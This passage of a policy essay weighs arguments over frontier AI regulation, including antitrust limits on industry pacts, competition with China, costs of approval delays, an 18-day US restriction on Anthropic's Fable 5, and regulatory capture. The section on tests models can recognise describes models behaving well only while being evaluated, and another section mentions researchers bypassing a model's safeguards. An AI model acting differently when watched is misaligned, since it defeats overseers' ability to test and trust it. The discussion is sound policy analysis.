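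A threshold needs a measure that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). A shared measure would show each company how far behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race that becomes more dangerous when teams have this kind of information. But the teams in that model have no rules to obey, and regulators would need the scores to enforce a legal limit based on perplexity.

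The AI Futures Project objects to thresholds of this kind. Lifland writes that nobody can yet assess a model's risk well enough to avoid disputed judgements, and he would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than it can judge a safety argument. He still supports letting the government block dangerous models, because he thinks companies would weigh the risks worse than the government would.

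### Why the companies can't simply agree

The companies could try to slow down together without a law. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one.

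Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem in his first essay and asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies had already made an illegal agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint uses the executives' own public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew their conduct was risky.

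The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The AI companies can still argue that they never reached an agreement, since each might have slowed down for its own reasons after reading what the others had written.

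The companies' request for an antitrust waiver has met hostility in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

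These suspicions reflect a real danger, because rivals that can meet privately to discuss how fast to improve their products can also discuss what to charge for them. A broad antitrust exemption may be unnecessary anyway. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an article by Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

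A statute would avoid most of the problem. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, each could comply without agreeing on anything with a competitor. Someone who distrusts a private pact between the largest AI companies therefore has a reason to prefer a public rule, as long as the companies don't write it.

### A third company, in China

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, has argued that burdensome rules would handicap the United States against China. The game can represent this objection by adding C, a Chinese company that the American penalty doesn't reach. In the original table, racing raises a company's payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2. With three companies, suppose that racing lowers the payoff of each of the other two by 2.

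| | A and B get | C gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No law: all three race** | 0 each | 0 |
| **American law: only C races** | 1 each | 4 |
| **International agreement: all three slow** | 3 each | 3 |

The American law still helps A and B, because neither is harmed by the other's racing anymore. But it helps C much more and leaves C alone in the lead. The table leaves out any harm a Chinese lead would do to the United States beyond the ordinary harm from a competitor, for instance if it gave China's armed forces an advantage. If that harm took a further 2 from both A and B, the law would leave them at −1 each, and they would be better off racing. So the disagreement is largely about whether falling behind China is worse than the added danger from American companies also racing each other.

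It also matters whether a slower United States would fall behind. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the automation of AI research by two months, which would reduce a seven-month lead to five. The longer delay he expects for white-collar work would reduce it to 2 to 3.5 months. These rough estimates assume that Chinese companies would keep up their speed, but if those companies learn partly by copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

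Sacks's objection is therefore fairly strong against long delays but weak against many other rules. Reporting an incident within 15 days, as California requires, takes some staff time but doesn't delay a company's next model. Even a 60-day wait would probably not erase the whole lead, although it would leave less room for later delays.

Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz notes that he supports three export-control bills for this purpose. Export controls would slow C down by denying it the chips it needs, rather than punish it for racing. If they work, the American companies can be more cautious, as the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* can when its lead is larger. But controls may also increase enmity, which makes teams less cautious in the model.

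### What China requires

China also regulates its generative AI companies. Since August 2023, those offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can delay the launch of a chatbot that fails to satisfy it. These controls before release are stronger than those in the United States, where federal testing is voluntary. Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated content.

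But the Chinese rules have different aims from Amodei's. They mostly cover what a chatbot tells the public, including whether its answers respect "core socialist values", and much less whether a model could escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A company could therefore use a powerful new model in its own laboratory to build the next one, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent.

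China is a poor example for either side of the debate over regulation. Its companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite compulsory checks before release, so such checks don't automatically cripple an industry. But they don't limit the pace of research, and they offer no assurance that China would slow down if the United States did.

### An international agreement

Lifland criticises Amodei from the opposite direction to Sacks. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so domestic rules would help but wouldn't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

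The three-company game shows why the threat to resume matters. If the American companies would slow down regardless, C would have no reason to sign an agreement, since it gets 4 by racing alone and only 3 by slowing with the others. If they would race unless C signed, C would get 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. A pause therefore gives China a reason to negotiate only if it depends on China's response.

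In June, Anthropic said it would support a full pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations described this as an extremely complex form of arms control. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He does want safety talks with China. The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting incidents, which he welcomed in his second essay.

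The hardest part of any agreement would be checking that the other side was keeping it. In the game, C could gain 1 by cheating until the others noticed, but would lose 3 compared with the agreement once they started racing again. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden long enough. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide. Better algorithms, which can get more out of the same chips, are much easier to hide.

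Some people expect the effort to fail among American companies, well before China is involved. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American after Anthropic's June proposal that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk did back Amodei's call in September, according to Parekh, but supporting an essay doesn't commit his company to anything. Holding back a model would be stronger evidence that he would accept a slowdown.

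Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, is gloomier than most supporters of regulation. He thinks that regulating AI is right but will probably fail. How much this should discourage lawmakers depends on how regulation would fail. Treaty negotiations that collapsed would do little harm if the American companies had kept working in the meantime. But a treaty that the United States obeyed and China secretly broke could be worse than no treaty.

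## What regulators do not know, what delay costs, and how power can be abused

The case for a common rule depends on officials being able to choose a sensible one, enforce it without losing much of AI's benefit, and apply it fairly. Opponents of regulation doubt all of this. Their objections would apply even without competition from China or any other foreign rival.

### The knowledge problem

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that officials lack the knowledge to plan an economy centrally. In his account, an economy depends on countless particular facts, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half-empty. The people on the spot know these facts, but a planner doesn't. Prices let everyone else respond to them anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

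The same argument applies to AI if safety depends on details that change quickly (such as which tricks currently get past a model's filters), if those details are spread among engineers, customers and outside researchers, and if an agency cannot collect them in time to act on them. Officials who prescribe particular safeguards would then often choose the wrong ones. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* accepts much of this. It says that governments have some skill at evaluating models but the private sector has more, and suggests that industry bodies do the evaluations under government supervision, an arrangement already used in finance and electric power.

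Hayek's argument is a good reason not to let a ministry design filters, but a poor reason to leave safety to the market, because prices only reflect costs that somebody pays. OpenAI paid nothing for the risk that its July test posed to Hugging Face, so no price gave it a reason to reduce that risk. Hayek accepted that the price system couldn't deal with harms of this kind. His example in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) was factory smoke, which harms people other than the factory's owner.

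His argument also favours the person on the spot because that person knows more, but with frontier AI there may be no such person. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that a model can have abilities its own makers don't know about at first. Leaving the decision to the developer doesn't solve this problem, though a duty to report what testers find at least lets other people use what they learn.

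### Rules that come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a government can change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but can't yet foresee what harm it will cause. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

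Winter and Bullock give two American examples of rules written without foreseeing how technology would change. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If Newsom had signed it, DeepSeek's much cheaper R1 would have made that threshold outdated within months, and California would have needed another bill to correct it.

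The European Union's AI Act is a larger case. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, explains that lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. But the incident rules still reflect the earlier draft. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI *system* that causes harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. That definition suits a faulty medical device better than a model that misbehaves in its developer's laboratory. The July attack hurt nobody and did little damage, so it is unclear whether the definition would require a company to report a similar one.

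Europe has partly closed the gap without amending the Act. Developers who sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. Other gaps are harder to close. Winter and Bullock note that the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, can't change that. Companies are often unsure whether modifying a model creates a new one, with a full set of new duties.

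The timetable has also slipped. The Act became law in 2024 and won't take full effect until 2028. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which lawmakers had planned from the beginning. The rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk rules moved to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, has kept to its schedule, and the AI Office's power to enforce it began on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI began the same day, as planned.

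Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. But besides moving dates, the amendments simplified the duties of smaller organisations and widened the restrictions on sexual deepfakes, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from the European research project ALFIE. So the EU was able to correct its law within two years, at least where most people agreed on the problem. We do not yet know whether the rules for frontier models reduce risk, since the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

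Collingridge thought governments could act before they understood a technology, but should prefer decisions that were easy to reverse if they turned out to be wrong. For AI, this might mean letting an agency update a threshold instead of fixing it in a statute, or writing a rule that takes effect only if models reach a specified ability. Winter and Bullock recommend both. Each gives officials more discretion, which is a drawback for anyone who worries about how officials will use it.

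### Tests that a model can recognise

Even an agency with excellent staff might learn less from testing than it hopes, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models in the study are now well out of date, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests.

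Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 of them and passes every safe model. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1%. Now suppose that half the dangerous models recognise the test. The test catches 90% of the other 50, or 45, so 55 of the 955 models that pass are dangerous, or nearly 6%. An official who doesn't know how many models recognised the test can't tell which figure is right.

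This is a serious objection to any law that treats passing a test as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to testing itself, because a developer relying on its own tests has the same problem. Testers can also watch how a model behaves after release, or examine its internal workings for signs that it has detected a test. Both require more access than a regulator would get from a finished product, which is one argument for placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

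### What a 60-day wait costs

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, has objected more to the delays regulation would cause than to regulators' ignorance. In August he said an agency for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (The DMV is the often-mocked state office that licenses American drivers.) His argument holds only if testing would delay useful models and the loss from that delay would be greater than the harm testing prevents.

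Suppose a new model would be worth $100 million a day, so a 60-day wait costs $6 billion. Suppose also that testers use the time to find and fix a flaw, which lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The wait is then worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $600 billion, since 1% of that is $6 billion. In general, a wait of *D* days is worthwhile when *rH* is greater than *Dv*, where *r* is the reduction in the chance of disaster, *H* is the cost of the disaster and *v* is the model's value per day.

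The formula doesn't always favour caution. In the earlier example of a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, removing the risk entirely would save $1 billion in expectation. That would justify a wait of up to 10 days, but not 60. Someone who wants a long wait has to believe either that the danger is much greater or that the wait would do more than make one model safer, for instance by giving researchers time to learn things that apply to later models.

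The figure of $100 million a day is at least the right order of magnitude. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, or about $178 million a day for all its products. Customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, so the loss could be higher. But they could keep using older models during the wait, and would lose only the improvement. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also restrict the use of a new model for AI research rather than its sale, so customers would notice it mainly because future models would arrive later.

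Some of the harm from delay is hard to express in dollars. The Economist argues that if regulators held back several generations of powerful models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in capability when the models came out. People could also die if delay held back a model that would have helped find a drug or secure a hospital's computers. Officials may give these harms too little weight, because the public will blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster, but nobody can identify a patient who died because a useful model came late.

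### Evidence from drugs and apps

Economists have long studied delay in the approval of medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Until then they had needed to show only that a drug was safe, and could normally sell it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used the relationship between market size and the number of new drugs from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how many would have appeared without the change. He estimated about 41 a year after 1962, but only 16 a year appeared. Peltzman found little sign that the law had kept out many ineffective drugs, and estimated that it cost patients as much, on balance, as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

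His projection attributes the whole shortfall to the law, although other things changed in the 1960s. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had adopted milder controls. Over the decade, new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules explain only a halving, which is still a large drop. Critics also objected that counting new drugs treats a minor variant of an existing pill as equal to a breakthrough.

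A staff shortage caused part of the delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approval times fell by about half over the next decade. Sacks's queue would likewise depend on how many competent testers an AI agency had.

In a more recent study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. They used a model of which apps developers would launch and people would use to estimate that the law reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. This estimate doesn't include the value of better privacy.

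The GDPR reached almost the whole app market at once, which left no good comparison group for judging how much of the collapse in new apps it caused. Google also tightened its technical requirements for apps in 2018, which probably drove out some neglected ones. Even if the GDPR caused most of the fall, the Illinois law is unlikely to cause a similar mass exit, because it spares smaller developers most of its duties, while the GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as large companies.

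Drug approval is a closer parallel to a law that makes companies wait for permission. But a drug trial has to show that a medicine works, which can take years of observing patients, whereas most proposals for frontier AI would test for a few catastrophic dangers. The drug evidence is therefore a reason to keep the list of tests short and set a deadline for the agency, but it doesn't provide an estimate of what AI testing would cost.

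### Food, cars and aircraft

Supporters of regulation often reply that other industries thrive under safety rules. Kahn repeats a favourite line of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that anyone selling sandwiches in San Francisco faces more rules than the leading AI companies do. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn makes a similar point about cars, and adds that the United States won the Cold War while strictly controlling nuclear material.

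These examples refute the claim that regulation always destroys an industry. They don't show that any particular rule does more good than harm, since San Francisco might have had 4,000 restaurants with simpler rules. A restaurant inspector visits from time to time but doesn't approve each new sandwich. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall if a car turns out to be unsafe. Neither system creates a queue for approval before release, so these examples don't address Sacks's complaint about such a queue.

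Amodei has offered aviation as his model for regulating AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and flying has become very safe. But certification typically takes five to nine years, which is workable for an aircraft that stays in service for decades but not for an AI model that its maker replaces within months. Inspectors also understand how wings fail much better than anyone understands how a frontier model fails. Approval can also go wrong when an agency relies on the company it is supposed to check. The FAA left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI agency without its own experts could make the same mistake.

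Nuclear technology supports both sides of the argument over regulation. Winter and Bullock say that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because countries instead burned coal and other fuels that pollute the air. Yet almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. How strictly a government should regulate AI depends partly on whether AI more closely resembles nuclear power or nuclear weapons, and frontier models have some features of each.

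Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. He cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The review is useful evidence about the cost of compliance but weaker evidence about compulsory waiting, because a factory can usually keep selling its products while it installs a filter.

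### The 18-day restriction on Claude Fable 5

The third objection is that officials may use powers meant for safety to punish companies they dislike or extract favours. In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model off the market, although no law on frontier AI gave it that power.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it didn't want them used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged that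 decision in court.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter not to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

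The two sides disagree about why the US government directed that access to Fable 5 be suspended. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Sacks said that this made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

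Anthropic later tested that comparison, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is hard to see what technical finding justified a worldwide shutdown.

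Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious flaws, and computing power for official research.

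Some evidence suggests that the government had a grudge against Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Economist thought this had calmed fears of a vendetta, though it still accused the government of making up rules as it went along. Outsiders can't tell whether a grudge motivated the order, partly because the government never had to explain itself in public.

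### A law that nobody wrote for AI

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which normally restrict foreign sales of goods such as advanced chips. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

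The law fits this use badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreigners of every nationality but cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. Users also never see the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic "exported" its technology to them. The article calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, before a court settled the question.

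Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had assessed the risk itself and the letter needed no review by other departments. He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the President's June order on early access to new models. That order describes the early access as voluntary, but a company that has watched a rival lose its main product for 18 days may not feel free to refuse.

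Anthropic and Rozenshtein think the episode counts against acting without a statute, but not against regulation itself. In a statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The absence of an AI law didn't protect the company, because officials who wanted to stop a model stretched an old law to do it. Anyone who opposes new legislation because they distrust the government therefore has to explain what would prevent this from happening again.

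Opponents can reply that a statute would make the power stronger. Anthropic had a good chance of winning in court because the legal basis was doubtful, and it would have a much worse chance against an order that Congress had clearly authorised. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, the same official who sent the June letter. Even a provisional order could last more than twice as long as the restriction on Fable. The company's right to a hearing and a court challenge would be an improvement on a private letter, but its customers might wait longer to get the model back.

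A statute would restrain officials only if it also prevented them from using export controls to get around it. Otherwise the government could choose between a fair procedure and an unfair one. The order in which powers take effect also matters. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Under one of them, the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, an official could block a model without most of the new system in place to guide the decision.

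So the June restriction is good evidence against giving one official a broad power to block models, whether under an old law or a new one. It isn't evidence against incident reporting or audits, because neither lets anyone switch off a product. It also shows that a law granting a blocking power would need to require published standards, written reasons, a technical finding from someone outside the political chain of command, and quick court review.

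### Building capacity and keeping options open

Winter and Bullock reply to all three objections. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI might transform society within ten years and that nobody knows how. Since an agency needs years to hire experts and learn to handle sensitive information, a government that waits for certainty will begin too late.

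Most of their recommendations would produce information or skill rather than restrictions. They want developers to report to the government, outside auditors to check the companies, and the law to protect employees who reveal a serious danger. They also want Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has about ten times the funding, and they consider even that far too little. The burden on companies could be very small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

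The "radical" part is the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should pay almost any price to prepare, because even a 5% chance of making the arrival of such a technology go better would justify the money. This reasoning would support nearly any project with a small chance of helping, so it needs a limit. They set one by rejecting measures that would significantly slow innovation.

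They concede a good deal to the opponents of regulation. They agree that governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and they reject both a ban on AI research and a licensing system like the FDA's. They also accept that losing innovation does serious harm, so they choose measures that have little effect on it. On abuse of power, they admit that there is "no solution to this age-old problem". They deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list of measures, partly because of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. They published the essay in April, and two months later the Commerce Department gave another reason to leave those powers out.

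They also concede to supporters of stricter rules that preparation may stop being enough. If a model posed an obvious and terrible danger, information about it would be useful only if someone had the authority to act. Winter and Bullock don't say what evidence should trigger the change from preparing to regulating, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that a government waiting for unmistakable evidence will get it late. A lack of emergency powers might not keep officials from acting in the meantime. In June they acted within three days of a release, using a law that Congress had written for other purposes.

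## Regulatory capture: what it is and how to test for it

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they govern, or a few firms in it, at the public's expense. Critics of AI regulation often warn of this. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, for instance, predicts that tougher rules would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Because that prediction is about what a law would do, people can check much of it against the law's text without knowing what anyone at Anthropic privately wants.

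### What counts as capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the theory its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. An industry can offer politicians votes and money, and in return it may want a subsidy, a limit on new competitors, a handicap for substitute products or help keeping prices up. Consumers seldom read such rules or resist them, because each consumer loses so little. If a rule takes $5 from each of 100 million people and gives the money to five firms, each firm gains $100 million, so the firms will hire lobbyists to get it passed.

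In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard of proof for capture than Stigler's theory, which makes it sound almost automatic and can lead people to assume that any rule an industry likes is bad. Under their test, someone who alleges capture must give a defensible account of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule, and weak if the rule still does some good on balance.

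The original cap on the dye works, which cost the plants $4 million a year and saved the town $10 million, wasn't capture, even though it gave Harrow an advantage. It would be capture if Harrow persuaded the state to require the exact filter Harrow had already installed, although cheaper ones clean the water just as well. If that raised the total cost to $7 million, the capture would be weak, because the law would waste $3 million a year but still be worth having. If the cost rose to $12 million, the capture would be strong, because the law would do more harm than good. If the state's own engineers had picked the expensive filter by mistake, the waste would be the same, but it wouldn't be capture.

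### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The clearest American case comes from aviation. In 1938, with the airlines' support, Congress put routes and fares under federal control, which the Civil Aeronautics Board soon took over. Sixteen established airlines received the right to fly the main long-distance routes. In 40 years the Board never approved another such "trunk" carrier, a record that the columnist Erick Erickson cites in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the industry and granted none.

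The Board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with the fares it controlled. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as one from Boston to Washington, which is only slightly longer. Worse weather and busier airports in the north-east might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The airlines had argued against new competitors in case after case, and most of the large ones at first opposed the 1978 law that ended the controls. So the public had a clear interest in cheaper flights, the Board repeatedly decided against that interest, and the airlines worked to bring those decisions about.

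The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the country needed another airline, while the FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, checks whether aircraft are safe. A safety agency can still keep competitors out by requiring needlessly expensive tests, but a power to reject a company because the market already has enough of them would be a much clearer warning sign of capture. None of the proposals that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in 2026 includes such a power.

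### Lobbying, rivals' costs, and bootleggers and Baptists

Capture is only one possible result of lobbying, so lobbying alone doesn't prove it, although people often treat it as proof. A company that explains to a senator how its models work may even improve the law. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Such an imbalance makes capture more likely, but it doesn't show that any law got worse.

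*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) describes a subtler strategy, in which a company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose a new requirement adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2. The large firm earns an extra $1 on every unit it sells. Customers pay $2 more per unit, which might be a fair price for a safer product or a pure loss.

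Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a theory of alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was the laws in some American states that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers gained a day without legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also suited the bootleggers.

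An alliance of this kind can explain why a law takes an expensive form, though it doesn't show whether Sunday closing is a good idea. In the 1970s, American environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining companies wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The resulting rules required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even where burning low-sulphur western coal would have been a cheaper way to cut pollution.

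People with different motives may ally for or against AI regulation. People who fear a catastrophe may want the same testing law as a company that already runs the tests. Researchers who believe in open software may oppose that law alongside investors whose startups depend on free models. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies may sincerely support regulation, and that more self-interested ones may then co-opt their position. For either alliance, it is useful to ask whether a cheaper or fairer rule would achieve the same public purpose.

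### Capture that weakens a rule

Stigler's theory mainly describes industries that want regulation. But a company may gain more by weakening, delaying or stopping a rule. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. In the AI debate, "regulatory capture" usually means the other kind, in which market leaders ask for strict rules to keep competitors out.

In 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024, most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak AI regulation or none. Several described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, for instance by widening its exemption for open-source models. Only three discussed the use of AI rules against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully. Anthropic's revenue shows that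 this reason no longer holds. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter to companies that pay for "billion-dollar training runs", which is still a good point.

Interviews suit this subject because much influence leaves no public record. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, and in 13 to advocacy such as private meetings and dinners. But Wei and colleagues chose people partly for convenience and left out current employees of the main AI developers. Their study shows what informed outsiders had noticed or feared by early 2024, but it can't show how often companies changed a law or whether the changes hurt the public. Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy.

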